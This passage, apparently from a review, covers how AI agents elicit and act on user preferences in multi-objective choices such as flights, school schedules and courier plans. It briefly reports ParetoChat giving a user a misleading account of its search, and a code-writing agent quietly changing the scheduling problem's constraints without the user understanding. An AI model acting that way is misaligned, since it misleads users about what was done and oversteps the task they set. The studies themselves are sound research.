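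Sukkerd and colleagues set a task closer to checking an agent's work. Participants saw the robot's plan and had to decide whether it was the best available for a given set of preferences. The contrastive explanations significantly improved their accuracy and confidence. This matters for delegation because users may never notice a wrong trade-off by themselves. But the participants were judging a plan the robot had already chosen, which is easier than picking one from a long list.

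Five experts are too few to show how large an effect is, or whether explanations mislead some people while helping others. One unusually quick participant could account for much of the difference. Experts are also used to reading trade-offs, so their results are weak evidence of how a customer who has never seen a Pareto front would do. The 32 negotiators were a broader group, but they came from local universities and institutions and were 25 years old on average. Their study could also reliably detect only medium or large effects.

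Scoring would be a problem even with a bigger sample, because an experimenter can't tell whether someone chose well without knowing which option was best for them. These experiments avoid the problem by assigning participants their preferences, for example as a table of points. They therefore test whether people can find the option that fits a known goal, whereas someone booking their own flight may still be working out their goal.

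### When the best amount is in the middle

The argument for showing people a Pareto set assumes that it contains their favourite option. Özer and Wolfert (2026), in *Ordering Is Not Deciding*, point out that it may not. Dominance requires that more of each objective is always better or always worse, but people sometimes want a particular amount. Suppose a traveller wants a layover of about two hours, long enough to make the connection without being tedious. Three tickets cost 550 dollars each, with layovers of 45 minutes, two hours and six hours. An agent that minimises layovers keeps only the 45-minute ticket, and one that maximises them keeps only the six-hour ticket, so in either case the traveller never sees the two-hour ticket they would have bought.

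Özer and Wolfert constructed six design problems with two objectives each. In the "rectangle" problems, any value of one objective can go with any value of the other, while in the "circle" problems the values constrain each other. For each problem, they computed the Pareto fronts for all four combinations of minimising and maximising the objectives, pooled them, and checked whether the pooled set contained the most preferred design.

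| Problem | People | Possible designs | Preference on first objective | Preference on second objective | Best design kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Rectangle | Less is better | More is better | Yes |
| 2 | 1 | Rectangle | Less is better | Peak in the middle | No |
| 3 | 1 | Circle | Less is better | Peak in the middle | Yes |
| 4 | 1 | Circle | Peak in the middle | Peak in the middle | No |
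| 5 | 2 | Circle | Opposed, straight lines | Same peak for both | Yes |
| 6 | 2 | Circle | Opposed, curved | Same peak for both | No |

The layover example works like problem 2. On the rectangle, each front is a single corner, and a preference for a middle value puts the best design between two corners. In problem 3 the best design is on one of the fronts because it lies on the edge of the circle, and the four fronts together cover the whole edge. In problem 4 it lies inside the circle, so it is on none of the fronts.

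Özer and Wolfert acknowledge that three misses out of six do not show how often this happens in practice. They built the problems to show that there is no general guarantee, and one counterexample would have been enough. In *Preference-Based Optimisation for Integrated Design and Group Decision-Making*, Wolfert (2026) argues that preferences for a middle value are common, citing urban density and project timing as examples. In travel, people often prefer a middle value for departure times and layovers, but rarely for price or total hours.

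Özer and Wolfert conclude that Pareto filtering shouldn't come first. They recommend a method called IMAP, which Wolfert has helped develop. People state their preference functions and weights at the start, and IMAP combines these into one score and maximises it over all the designs. IMAP necessarily finds the best design in all six problems, because the same score defines which design is best. The comparison therefore tests the filter but not whether real people could supply the functions and weights, which is the difficulty with stating preferences in advance.

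There is a simpler reply, which is to restate the objective as closeness to the target. If t is the ideal layover and f(x) is the layover on ticket x, the agent minimises

|f(x) − t|

instead of f(x). The two-hour ticket then scores zero and dominates the other two. The same change rescues the best designs in problems 2 and 4, since each has the best possible value on both restated objectives. Özer and Wolfert tried every combination of minimising and maximising, but they didn't test this one.

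Problem 6 needs a slightly different fix, because its peak on the first objective appears only when the two people's opposed preferences are added. Treating each person's satisfaction with each objective as a separate objective keeps the best design among the Pareto-optimal ones there too. The best design is the one with the highest weighted sum of those satisfactions, and the winner of a weighted sum is always Pareto-optimal. So the objection is right that filtering on raw quantities can lose the best option, but dominance is still a safe filter when people always want more, or always want less, of each objective.

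Measuring closeness only by distance from the target can eliminate the option a person prefers. A traveller who wants a two-hour layover but worries about missing the connection may prefer one 40 minutes too long to one 30 minutes too short. If both tickets cost the same, the shorter layover would eliminate the longer one because it is closer to two hours. The agent can avoid this by treating time below the target and time above it as separate objectives. Neither ticket then dominates the other, so both stay on the list.

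The larger drawback is that the user has to name the target before the agent computes the set, which removes part of the approach's appeal. If the traveller later decides on a four-hour layover to meet a friend, the agent has to filter the tickets again, and it can do so only if it saved the ones it filtered out. Still, naming a target requires far less of the user than specifying a full preference function with weights.

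Sometimes the user doesn't need to name a target, because the middle value is a compromise between two other objectives. Wolfert describes the timing of a project as a trade-off between the risk of rushing and the cost of delay. People want less of both, so an agent can measure them separately and leave the compromise to the user. For layovers, the two objectives would be the chance of missing the connection and the time spent waiting. All three tickets would then be Pareto-optimal, and the traveller could pick the two-hour one without telling the agent that two hours was ideal. The drawback is that the list gets longer and the traveller has one more objective to weigh, which is a problem if people start to struggle somewhere between three and five.

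## Forming preferences while exploring the options

On the third view, the agent uses the user's reaction to each proposal to decide what to look for next. The user does not state a trade-off before seeing any flights or choose from the whole Pareto set at the end.

The best reason to work this way is that people find out what they want by seeing what they can get. A traveller who asks for an eight-hour trip learns that the shortest one takes nine hours and costs 900 dollars, and may then decide that 13 hours would be fine. Chen, Truong and colleagues (2025), in *Interactive Multi-Objective Probabilistic Preference Learning with Soft and Hard Bounds*, describe a similar process in brachytherapy, which treats cancer with a radiation source inside the body. A clinician might want to cover more than 95 per cent of the tumour while keeping the bladder's dose below 601 centigrays. If every plan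 with that much coverage brings the bladder close to its limit, the clinician may settle for less coverage. Weights set at the start would not reflect this change of mind. Showing all the plans at the end isn't practical either, because computing enough of them can take hours and the patient is under anaesthetic.

The user also has fewer options to examine. In Ceyhan's tests, problems with three objectives had about 4,900 Pareto-optimal options on average, but simulated users (programs that stand in for people) finished after examining between 6 and 25 of them, depending on the method.

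People may also accept a decision more readily if they helped to make it. Drossman, Jacquillat and Martin (2026) recount in *Let's Have a Conversation* that an attempt to use optimisation to reset Boston's school start times failed because the people affected felt excluded. In San Francisco, researchers instead built tools that let parents, principals and administrators explore the possible schedules themselves.

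### Three ways to steer the search

In the reference-point method, the user names the values they would like to reach, such as 650 dollars and 12 hours. No such flight has to exist. The agent then picks the option x that minimises

the largest of (fᵢ(x) − qᵢ) / rᵢ over all objectives i,

where qᵢ is the value the user asked for and rᵢ is the range among the Pareto-optimal options, 500 dollars and 11 hours as before. This is the Chebyshev rule with equal weights, except that it measures from the user's wish instead of the ideal point. A small multiple of the sum of the gaps again breaks ties. The table gives the gaps for the first wish, and the last column gives the result after the user changes it to 600 dollars and 16 hours.

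| Flight | Price gap from 650 | Time gap from 12 | Larger gap | Larger gap from (600, 16) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.50 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.36 |
| B | −0.20 | 0.27 | 0.27 | −0.09 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| D | 0.50 | −0.27 | 0.50 | 0.60 |

The agent first returns C, which misses the wish by 50 dollars and one hour. Seeing a real flight at 700 dollars, the user realises they would rather spend less and travel longer, and revises the reference point. The agent then returns B. The larger of its two gaps is negative because B is 50 dollars cheaper and an hour shorter than the user asked for. The method therefore keeps looking for improvements after it has met the wish. It also always returns a flight, whereas a hard limit of eight hours would have left the user with none.

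In NIMBUS, another interactive method, the user specifies how each objective should change from the current option. The user can choose to improve an objective as far as possible, improve it to a stated value, keep it as it is, let it worsen to a stated limit, or let it change freely. Suppose the agent has shown B, and the user wants a shorter trip and will let the price rise to 750 dollars. The agent returns C, the shortest flight within that price. If the user had asked for a shorter trip at the same price, the agent would have found none and returned B again.

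That second answer is useful too, because the user learns from it that any shorter flight costs more. "Keep" becomes more useful with three or more objectives. For example, a traveller could ask for a shorter trip with the same number of connections and let only the price rise. The version of NIMBUS that Ceyhan tested turns each set of answers into up to four scalarisations, so the user may get several candidates to compare.

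NAUTILUS begins with a poor combination of values and improves every objective at each step. For the flights, it could start at 900 dollars and 20 hours, the worst values among A to D. Suppose the first step goes halfway to C, reaching 800 dollars and 16.5 hours. Only B and C are at least that good on both objectives, so the user can still get a price as low as 550 dollars or a trip as short as 13 hours. If the user wants the price to fall faster, the next step can end at B.

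The intermediate values don't belong to any real flight, but they let the user choose a direction without giving up something they already have. This matters if people dislike losses more than they like equal gains. The user still loses options along the way, as when the first step ruled out A and D, so the agent needs to show which values are still within reach and let the user go back.

### Soft limits, hard limits and a check for missed options

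In Chen and colleagues' system, Active-MoSH, users set a hard limit and a soft limit for each objective. The soft limit is a level they would like to reach. In the paper's example, the clinician requires coverage above 90 per cent and hopes for 95, and requires a bladder dose below 601 centigrays, preferably below 513. An option scores 0 on an objective at the hard limit and 1 at the soft limit. Improvement beyond the soft limit adds less to the score, and after a certain point adds nothing.

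Suppose a traveller sets a hard limit of 800 dollars and a soft limit of 600 on price, and a hard limit of 16 hours and a soft limit of 12 on travel time. Flight A is too long and flight D is too expensive. C scores 0.5 on price and 0.75 on time, while B scores slightly above 1 on price but only 0.25 on time. If both objectives matter equally and the agent ranks the flights by their lower score, it picks C.

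In each round of the local search, Active-MoSH shows a small set of options and the user moves one limit. From this move, the program infers which options interest the user most, and it updates a statistical model of their weights and limits. It then picks a new set that should include a good option for any plausible weights. The inference can be wrong, however. A traveller who cuts the maximum price from 800 to 700 dollars may want to spend as little as possible, but Active-MoSH would give priority to options priced just under 700 dollars.

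The global check, T-MoSH, looks for good options that the user's limits have excluded. It relaxes one hard limit slightly and searches for an option that beats the best value found so far on another objective. With the limits above, raising the maximum price by 100 dollars would allow D, which is four hours shorter than C. If the check finds nothing, the user has some reason to believe that a small change wouldn't help. But the result depends on the size of the change. If the check raised the price limit by only 50 dollars, it would miss D, and the user might be wrongly reassured.

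Chen and colleagues first tested the system on simulated users, in two mathematical benchmarks with two and three objectives, an engineering design problem and a real brachytherapy case. They compared it with asking users to choose between two options or to rank several. Active-MoSH generally found better options for the same amount of feedback, with each moved limit counted as twice the work of a choice between two options. But the simulated users already had a target and moved the limits towards it. The simulations also assumed that the check increases confidence, so whenever it found a better option while the target was still outside the limits, the simulated user moved the next limit 5 per cent further.

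They then recruited 21 online workers to choose pictures of Albert Einstein or Barack Obama for the cover of an educational magazine, balancing realism against vivid colour. The participants used four methods: Active-MoSH with the check, choosing between pairs, ranking all the pictures shown, and ranking only some of them. By the second round, Active-MoSH had shown them better pictures than pairwise choice or full ranking, with an adjusted p-value of about 0.05 for each comparison. Its advantage over partial ranking wasn't statistically significant.

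The results on trust were mixed. Chen and colleagues reasoned that people who trust the process will stop soon after they see a good option, but by this measure Active-MoSH was not significantly better than any of the other methods. When asked directly, participants rated their trust in it at 4.5 out of 5, compared with 3.5 to 4.0 for the others. They also found it more mentally demanding, rating it 3.75 against 2.25 to 3.0. These results come only from people's second session, to allow for the novelty of the system. Nobody used Active-MoSH without the check, so the study doesn't show whether the check or the limits made people trust it more.

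### Steering in ordinary language

People still have to give the program numbers when they move limits or name reference points. Ceyhan's ParetoChat lets them write messages instead. A language model uses the message and the session history to choose one of the scalarisations the solver supports and set its weights, priorities, limits or reference point. Ordinary optimisation software does the search. ParetoChat then shows the result and explains how it translated the request, and the person can respond.

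In Ceyhan's example, a user planning deliveries first asked for an equal balance between cost and time. ParetoChat used a weighted sum with equal weights and returned an option costing 9,000 euros and taking 36 minutes. When the user then asked for around 30 minutes, ParetoChat set a reference point and returned an option at 25,000 euros and 34 minutes. The user objected to the cost and asked for something in between, so ParetoChat restricted the search to values between those of the two earlier options and found one at 14,000 euros and 35 minutes.

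An option that took exactly 30 minutes did exist, and it cost 100,000 euros. According to Ceyhan, ParetoChat passed over it because the user had earlier asked for balance, which may have been a sensible reading of the request. But ParetoChat told the user that it had looked for a time as close as possible to 30 minutes, so someone willing to pay for 30 minutes would have concluded that no option took 30 minutes.

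Ceyhan compared ParetoChat with the reference-point method and NIMBUS on problems with two to four objectives. Gemini 2.5 Pro simulated the user. It wasn't given the utility function but could get a score for any option it had seen. One utility function was a weighted sum, and the other penalised large shortfalls from the ideal more heavily. The table combines results from all four types of problem. Regret is the utility lost by not getting the best option, here given as a percentage of the difference in utility between the best and worst Pareto-optimal options.

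| Utility function | Method | Options examined per run | Runs that found the best option (of 120) | Average regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | Reference point | 15.1 | 47 | 1.6% |
| Weighted sum | NIMBUS | 14.3 | 42 | 3.4% |
| Weighted sum | ParetoChat | 5.7 | 41 | 3.0% |
| Curved | Reference point | 17.6 | 56 | 0.5% |
| Curved | NIMBUS | 16.5 | 38 | 1.1% |
| Curved | ParetoChat | 6.1 | 29 | 2.1% |

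ParetoChat needed to show far fewer options than the other methods. Much of the difference arises because it shows one option at a time, while the others can show several. Its accuracy was close to theirs when utility was a weighted sum, but the reference-point method was the most accurate overall. ParetoChat was also slower, averaging three and a half to five and a half minutes of computing per session, while the others averaged less than a minute and a half.

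The comparison probably understates how much ordinary language helps people, because the simulated user was a language model. A language model can easily fill in a reference point for four objectives, whereas a customer may not know where to begin. ParetoChat is meant to remove this difficulty.

Some evidence from people suggests that language helps. In *Cooperative Design Optimization through Natural Language Interaction*, Niwa, Koyama and colleagues (2025) built a tool for designers who adjust the settings of an interface. An optimiser proposes a batch of designs, and a language model picks the one that best fits the designer's request and explains why. People felt more in control with this tool than when the optimiser led the search. It also performed as well as an earlier tool that made designers specify numerical ranges, and it took less mental effort to use.

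### When the translation goes wrong

Ceyhan also tried ParetoChat on past data from the delivery company Just Eat Takeaway, where software assigns orders to couriers. In one case with 449 orders, the user asked for the smallest possible delivery delay. ParetoChat gave delay a weight of 0.8 and returned a plan with a total delay of 288 minutes. The user asked it to go further and find the minimum, but it used the same weights and returned the same plan. When the user repeated the request, it raised the weight to 0.9 and reduced the delay to 285 minutes.

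ParetoChat put delay strictly first only when the user asked for "the lexicographic method" by name. Most users wouldn't know the word "lexicographic", and an interface in ordinary language shouldn't require it. The delay in the new plan was again 285 minutes, so the previous plan had already reached the lowest value found, but the user couldn't have known that. The new plan was also worse, with six more minutes of pickup delay and no improvement elsewhere. Ceyhan's solver doesn't guarantee the best plan even when the instruction is right.

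ParetoChat also translated similar requests inconsistently. In another case, the user asked it to minimise delivery delay and then, in the next message, to minimise pickup duration. It translated the first request into a strict priority and the second into a weighted sum. Ceyhan recommends showing users the settings so they can correct them. This works for an operations manager who understands weights, but a traveller who sees "price 0.4, time 0.6" would again have to judge numbers that are hard to interpret.

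### Testing whole conversations

A misunderstanding in one message matters less if the user can correct it in the next, so Drossman and colleagues tested whole conversations. Their agents had to assign ten San Francisco schools to one of three start times, which allows 59,049 schedules. Each simulated user played a parent, principal, administrator or transport coordinator. The user's hidden utility depended on one school's start time, whether the largest group of students starting together was small enough to keep bus costs down, and whether the average change from current times stayed within a limit.

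The 436 simulated users came from combining 109 utility functions with two ways of speaking, vague and precise, and two kinds of feedback. Each user talked to eight versions of the agent, giving 3,488 conversations. The table shows the results for the version with the most specialised instructions and tools, using GPT-4.1. An average score of 1 would mean that every user got their best possible schedule.

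| Type of exchange | Best schedule found | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| One message and one reply | 16.7% | 0.70 |
| One message that shares everything, and one reply | 26.3% | 0.75 |
| Full conversation | 65.1% | 0.93 |

Drossman and colleagues conclude that conversation helps people discover their preferences as well as disclose ones they were holding back. Discovery is hard to establish with these users, because each had a table of its own utilities from the start. They could still discover which combinations were possible and how to get the agent to produce them. Conversations also had more chances to succeed, because they lasted about six and a half turns on average and were scored on the best schedule found at any point, while a single exchange produced only one reply.

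The agent's design also made a large difference. A general-purpose chatbot with no special instructions found the best schedule in only 31.4 per cent of conversations. With GPT-5 the difference was smaller, as the chatbot found it in 44.7 per cent and the specialised agent in 63.3 per cent. Agents that wrote their own code could also change the problem without the user understanding the change. One offered to leave some schools without a start time. The simulated principal agreed, and the agent rewrote the model so that one school didn't need a start time. The specialised agent could only change the model through a few fixed operations, none of which allowed this.

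### Starting points and stopping too soon

A user's final choice may depend on which option they see first and on the path they take through the others. According to Ceyhan, Korhonen and Wallenius (1997) reported this from experiments and practical experience. Weighing losses more heavily than gains would be enough to cause it. Suppose a user values an hour at 45 dollars and counts anything they give up one and a half times. If the agent starts with B, switching to D means paying 350 dollars more, which feels like 525, to save six hours worth 270, so the user stays with B. If the agent starts with D, switching to B saves 350 dollars but adds six hours, which feels like losing 405, so the user stays with D. None of the other flights would make them switch from either one.

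An agent whose maker earns a commission on D could therefore sell more of it just by showing it first. NAUTILUS reduces this problem by starting from values nobody wants to keep. A simpler precaution is to show A and D together at the start, so that the user sees both extremes before getting attached to either. The agent could also start again from a different flight and see whether the user makes the same choice, though few people would repeat the search for an ordinary booking. Exploring without an agent has risks too. Niwa and colleagues note that designers who adjust settings by hand often fixate on one area and keep returning to it.

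People may also stop too soon. Korhonen and Wallenius observed that sessions often end after a few rounds, perhaps because people are satisfied or tired. ParetoChat's simulated users also stopped early. With three objectives and a weighted-sum utility, they found the best option in one of 30 runs. When Ceyhan told them to continue for at least 15 rounds, they found it in nine runs.

Stopping early isn't always a mistake, though. The longer sessions reduced average regret from 4.2 to 1.7 per cent but took about twice as many requests. A traveller might reasonably accept the small loss on a cheap flight, while a clinician choosing a treatment plan probably wouldn't. But real users can't see their regret, so they don't know how much another round might gain them.

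### What simulated users leave out

Tests with simulated users are cheap and repeatable. The school conversations cost about 800 dollars in total, and other researchers can rerun them with a new agent. Such tests are useful for finding faults, like the missing start time, and for comparing two designs under the same conditions.

The three simulation studies are much less useful for testing the main argument for exploration, which is that preferences take shape along the way, because each simulated user had a fixed utility function. Ceyhan's users learned about theirs through scores, but it never changed. A person who sees flight C and discovers that they care about arriving before dark has added an objective, which none of the simulated users could do. Ceyhan makes a similar point, describing the utility functions as a way to compare methods, not a full account of why people accept an option.

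Simulated users also get information that real people lack. In the school study, a tool showed them whether they had found the best possible schedule, and showed half of them what was still missing. Among vague speakers, 69.7 per cent succeeded with the fuller feedback and 44.0 per cent with only a yes or no. A real parent would have neither kind of feedback. Ceyhan's simulated users got an exact score for every option and followed instructions to explore widely before narrowing the search, which people may not do unprompted.

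In both studies of conversation, the same model generally played both the user and the agent. Two copies of GPT-4.1 may understand each other's hints better than either would understand a hurried traveller's, which would make the agents look better than they are. Simulations could also make the agents look worse than they are, since a real person can mention a sister in another city or send a photograph of their calendar. Only tests with people can show which effect is larger, and the test in which 21 workers chose magazine covers is too small to do so.

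Even if exploration works well with people, nobody has time to do it for every courier assignment. Ceyhan therefore plans to let managers explore past cases, infer their preferences from records of those sessions, and give those preferences to the software that assigns couriers in real time.

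## Letting the agent learn the person's preferences and choose

On the fourth view, the agent asks the user a few questions, learns enough about their preferred trade-off from the answers, and chooses for them. The user doesn't have to state a trade-off, inspect the whole Pareto set or steer a search.

If the user values every hour equally, at somewhere between 20 and 80 dollars, the agent can find their best flight with at most two questions. It first asks whether they would rather have B or D. A user who picks D values an hour at more than about 58 dollars, which makes D their best flight. If they pick B, the agent asks whether they would rather have A or B. A user who picks A values an hour at less than 30 dollars, and one who picks B values it at between 30 and about 58. In both cases, the flight they picked is their best one. The agent doesn't need to find out whether an hour is worth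 35 dollars or 55, because B is best at either figure.

The saving is larger when there are more options. If each answer rules out half of the remaining candidates, ten questions can single out one option from about a thousand, more than most people would read through. The agent can also reuse the answers for next month's booking if the user's preferences haven't changed.

### Limiting the worst case

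Sometimes the agent has to choose before the answers have settled the matter. One way to do so is minimax regret. For each flight, the agent works out the largest regret the user could suffer, given what it knows, and then picks the flight for which this figure is smallest:

choose x to minimise the largest value, over all possible v, of cost(x, v) − cost(best flight at v, v),

where v is the value of an hour and cost(x, v) is price + v × hours. A flight's regret is always largest at one end of the range, so the agent only needs to check 20 and 80 dollars.

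| Flight | Regret at 20 dollars an hour | Regret at 80 dollars an hour | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 380 | 380 |
| B | 50 | 130 | 130 |
| C | 160 | 120 | 160 |
| D | 280 | 0 | 280 |

Without asking anything, the agent would book B, which limits the user's regret to 130 dollars. The agent can use the same calculation to choose a question. If it asks "B or D?", the worst-case regret is 50 dollars if the user says B and zero if they say D. "A or B?" is a weaker first question. If the user says B, an hour could still be worth anything from 30 to 80 dollars. The agent would then book C, which has a worst-case regret of 120 dollars, compared with 130 for B. C is never very far from the best flight, though it isn't the best at any value of v.

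The agent can use minimax regret without knowing how likely each value is, but 80 dollars an hour then counts as much as 40, even if hardly any traveller values time so highly. In this form, the method also can't recover from a wrong answer. If a user who values an hour at 80 dollars clicks on B by mistake, the agent permanently rules out every value above 58 dollars, including the true one.

### Allowing for mistaken answers

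The noisy-choice model assumes that people usually pick the better option, and do so more often when its advantage is large. In its most common form, the probability that the user picks x over y is

P(x over y) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(u(x) − u(y)) / T)),

where u is the user's utility and T, the temperature, sets how error-prone they are. If the two options are equally good, the probability is one half. It approaches 1 as the difference in utility becomes large compared with T.

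The agent starts with a probability for each possible value of an hour and updates it by Bayes' rule:

P(v given the answer) ∝ P(the answer given v) × P(v).

Suppose it considers 20, 40 and 80 dollars equally likely and sets T at 100 dollars. It then asks "B or D?".

| Value of an hour | Probability before | Chance that this user says B | Probability after "B" | Probability after "D" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
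| 20 dollars | 33% | 91% | 49% | 8% |
| 40 dollars | 33% | 75% | 40% | 22% |
| 80 dollars | 33% | 21% | 11% | 70% |

After the answer "B", a value of 80 dollars an hour is unlikely but still possible, and later answers can make it likely again. The agent then books the flight with the highest expected utility. If utility is a weighted sum, this is the flight that is best at the average value of an hour, about 35 dollars after "B" and 66 dollars after "D". So in either case the agent books the flight the user picked.

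The agent has to guess the temperature, T. If it set T at 20 dollars, the same answer would reduce the probability of 80 dollars to less than 0.1 per cent, and one mistaken answer would do nearly as much damage as under minimax regret. The model also treats mistakes as random, but a user who tends to favour whichever flight they see first will keep making the same mistake, and further questions in the same order will make the agent more confident in the wrong value.

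### Utility functions of unknown shape

So far the agent has been learning a single number, because it assumed that utility is a weighted sum. A Gaussian process assumes only that similar options have similar utility. It estimates the utility of every combination of price and hours and measures how uncertain each estimate is. When the user picks B over D, the estimates rise for B and similar flights and fall for D and flights like it. Estimates for very different flights barely change and stay uncertain.

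The agent can use this uncertainty to decide what to show next. A common rule is to show the option x with the highest expected improvement,

E[max(0, u(x) − u(best option so far))].

An option can score well because its estimated utility is high, or because so little is known about it that it might turn out to be excellent.

Zintgraf, Roijers and colleagues (2018), in *Ordered Preference Elicitation Strategies for Supporting Multi-Objective Decision Making*, used Gaussian processes to choose from finished Pareto sets and tested whether some kinds of question work better than others. In the pairwise version, the user compares each new option with the winner of the previous comparison. In the ranking version, the user inserts each new option into an ordered list of all the earlier ones. In the clustering version, the user names the best option and sorts the others into groups, such as good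 and bad.

With simulated users and five objectives, the pairwise version was the slowest to find good options and ended with the lowest utility, especially when answers were noisy. Ranking generally did best, although its lead over clustering wasn't significant at high noise. Zintgraf and colleagues suggest that ranking helps because it also shows how the losing options compare with each other. This gives the agent a better picture of the whole utility function and helps it choose what to show next.

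The advantage disappeared when people answered the questions. Fifty online workers chose between job offers that differed in salary, days of working from home and length of probation. Each worker read a description of somebody's preferences and spent one minute each on pairwise, ranking and clustering questions. All three types led to jobs of similar utility. The workers answered about 15 pairwise questions in their minute but only 8 to 10 of the others, so a ranking question revealed more but took longer. They liked ranking best and clustering least, but most often felt that the program understood what they wanted when it asked pairwise questions.

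Two traffic experts from the city of Amsterdam then used the tool on a real problem with 11 objectives, all concerning delays and queues in one of the city's busiest areas. Out of 256 simulated settings, 75 were Pareto-optimal. The experts were satisfied after 22 and 20 questions in the pairwise sessions, and after 8 and 12 in the ranking sessions. They both arrived at the same setting by ranking but at different settings by pairwise comparison. Agreement between two colleagues is weak evidence that ranking led to the best setting for either of them. But both reached a choice they were happy with after far fewer than 75 questions, which is the main benefit we would hope for when an agent learns a person's preferences.

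Zintgraf and colleagues began with a finished set of options. *An Interactive Framework for Finding the Optimal Trade-off in Differential Privacy* (Yang, Rehn and colleagues, 2025) reviews later methods that learn the user's preferences while still computing the options, so they can concentrate on the part of the Pareto front that the user seems to like. Most of these methods still have the user compare options in pairs.

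### Picking a point on a hypothetical front

A pairwise answer gives the agent only one limit on the value of an hour. Suppose it instead asks the user to imagine three tickets, one for 450 dollars and 18 hours, one for 600 dollars and 14 hours, and one for 850 dollars and 10 hours. A user who picks the middle ticket values an hour at more than 37.50 dollars and less than 62.50. The agent can then book B, and the user's regret is at most 25 dollars. Whichever ticket they pick, their regret is at most 37.50 dollars, compared with 50 after "B or D?". None of the three tickets has to exist, so the agent can make up whichever prices and times reveal the most.

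Yang and colleagues use questions of this kind to help people choose a level of differential privacy. This technique adds random noise while a model learns from personal data, so that the result reveals very little about whether any one person's record was included. More noise gives stronger privacy but usually makes the model less accurate. The program draws a hypothetical curve of accuracy against privacy, and the user picks the point they like best. To interpret the answer, the program extends the noisy-choice model to all the points on the curve:

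P(point y) = exp(u(y) / T) / (sum of exp(u(z) / T) over every point z on the curve).

It then updates its estimate of the user's weights and draws a new curve, picking the one for which the user's answer should most improve the final choice. Between questions, it trains a model at one more privacy level to find where the real Pareto front lies.

On six datasets, the method estimated the weights of simulated users more accurately than six alternatives did, most of which asked people to choose between separate points. Yang and colleagues also isolated the effect of the questions by running a test that assumed the real front was known. Random pairs were the least informative, well-chosen pairs did about as well as random curves, and well-chosen curves did best, so it helped both to ask richer questions and to choose them carefully.

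These comparisons count questions, though, not the user's time. Finding the best point on a curve probably takes longer than choosing between two options, just as ranking took longer for the online workers. The tests also used simulated users, who chose by the same formula that the program used to interpret their choices. The program wouldn't have that advantage with real users.

Hypothetical options may also bias users or give them unrealistic expectations, which is why Zintgraf and colleagues showed people only achievable ones. A traveller who picks an imaginary 10-hour flight for 850 dollars may be disappointed to learn that the closest real one costs 900.

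### Deciding what to ask

An agent that uses a language model can ask about more than prices and hours, such as whether the user has to arrive by a certain time or is travelling with anyone. There are too many possible questions to try them all, so the agent needs a way to tell which are worth asking.

One measure is expected information gain. Entropy, written H, measures how uncertain the agent is about what the user wants, and the gain from a question is the amount by which the answer should reduce it:

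gain = H(before the question) − expected H(after the answer).

In the example with three possible values of an hour, the agent starts with 1.58 bits of uncertainty. Asking "B or D?" removes 0.29 bits on average, and asking "A or B?" removes 0.17.

But an answer can be informative without changing the booking. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues, 2026) therefore measures the value of information, which is the expected utility of the best choice after the answer minus that of the best choice now. By this measure, "B or D?" is worth about 18 dollars in the example. "A or B?" is worth nothing on its own, because the agent would book B whatever the user answered. It could still be worth asking if its answer and a later one could together change the booking, so an agent that looks only one question ahead can undervalue it.

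Calculating either measure exactly is rarely possible in conversation, because the agent would have to consider everything the user might want and every reply they might give. In *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) avoid this calculation during training, when the user's true goal is known. They reward a model for each question according to how much the answer raises the probability the model assigns to the true goal. If the model doesn't ask, the reward is zero. The simulated user gives details only in reply to specific questions, so the model can't get a high reward for a vague one.

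Deng and colleagues trained a small model this way on retail customer-service tasks, then had it ask questions on behalf of five different agents. It asked 1.2 questions per task, and the agents' average success rate on retail and airline tasks rose from 23.6 to 27.3 per cent. When a larger model without this training asked the questions, it asked 2.6 per task, and success fell slightly from 23.6 to 23.0 per cent. When they varied the maximum number of questions allowed, success peaked at an intermediate number. The agents' own limits also held the results down. One agent completed only 18 per cent of the tasks even with full instructions from the start.

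#### An experiment with 76 people

Pranav M R and colleagues trained a model to ask questions and tested its questions on people. In training, they hid some of the details in image descriptions and rewarded the model for recovering them by questioning a simulated user. With a patient simulated user and one question per hidden detail, the trained model recovered 78 per cent of the details and the original model 28 per cent. Without questions, both recovered about 14 per cent, so training had improved the model's questions rather than its guesses.

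In the preregistered study, each of the 76 participants saw an image and described it so that an image generator could reproduce it. They then answered up to 15 questions from an assistant, stopping whenever they liked. Everyone did three rounds with the original model and three with the trained one, in random order.

| Average per round | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 4.90 | 2.81 |
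| Gain in similarity to the reference description | 0.018 | 0.035 |
| Words exchanged | 195 | 267 |
| Duration in seconds | 534 | 440 |

People got better results with fewer questions and in less time, although they read and wrote more. The gains were small on the similarity scale, where 1 is a perfect match. A program computed the similarity scores by comparing meanings, and nobody asked the participants whether they liked the results better.

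The participants could also find answers by looking at the image, but a traveller who hasn't decided what an hour of their time is worth has no similar source to check. The study shows that a model can learn to draw out what people already know, which is only part of learning their preferences.

#### When to stop asking

Whether the agent should ask a question often depends on what it could ask next. A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) can represent the whole sequence. The user's real wish is a hidden state, which the agent can learn about only through the conversation. At each turn, the agent either asks something or commits to a choice. It receives a reward for a good choice and a small penalty for each turn, so it should stop asking when the penalties for further questions would outweigh the likely gain from them.

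In *Interactive Task Alignment as a POMDP*, Dai, He and colleagues (2026) built a test on this model. In the shopping version, a simulated user wants one of 15 similar products but starts with a vague request. Someone who wants a toy excavator, for example, might say only that they need something to keep a child busy. The assistant can talk to the user for up to 15 turns. After each turn, it ranks the 15 products in a separate conversation, which shows what it would choose at that point.

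The 14 language models that Dai and colleagues tested identified the right product 22 per cent of the time on average, compared with about 7 per cent for random guessing. On similar tests with professional work and coding, the averages were 28 and 32 per cent. Some models stopped asking questions very early, such as those in the GPT-5.4 family, which committed to an answer after one or two turns on average. But taking more turns didn't help much on its own. Qwen3.5-9B continued for more than six turns and found only 16 per cent of the products. Dai and colleagues ran the models with reasoning off or at its lowest setting, so the figures may understate what the models can do.

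They also had 50 people play the assistant, with five products and more specific opening requests. The people found the right product 48 per cent of the time, compared with 37 per cent for the best model and about 25 per cent for the median model. With so few sessions, the difference between people and the best model could be due to chance. When the models read the people's conversations, the median model's success rate rose to 49.5 per cent. Given good answers, the models could work out what the user wanted, but they weren't good at getting those answers.

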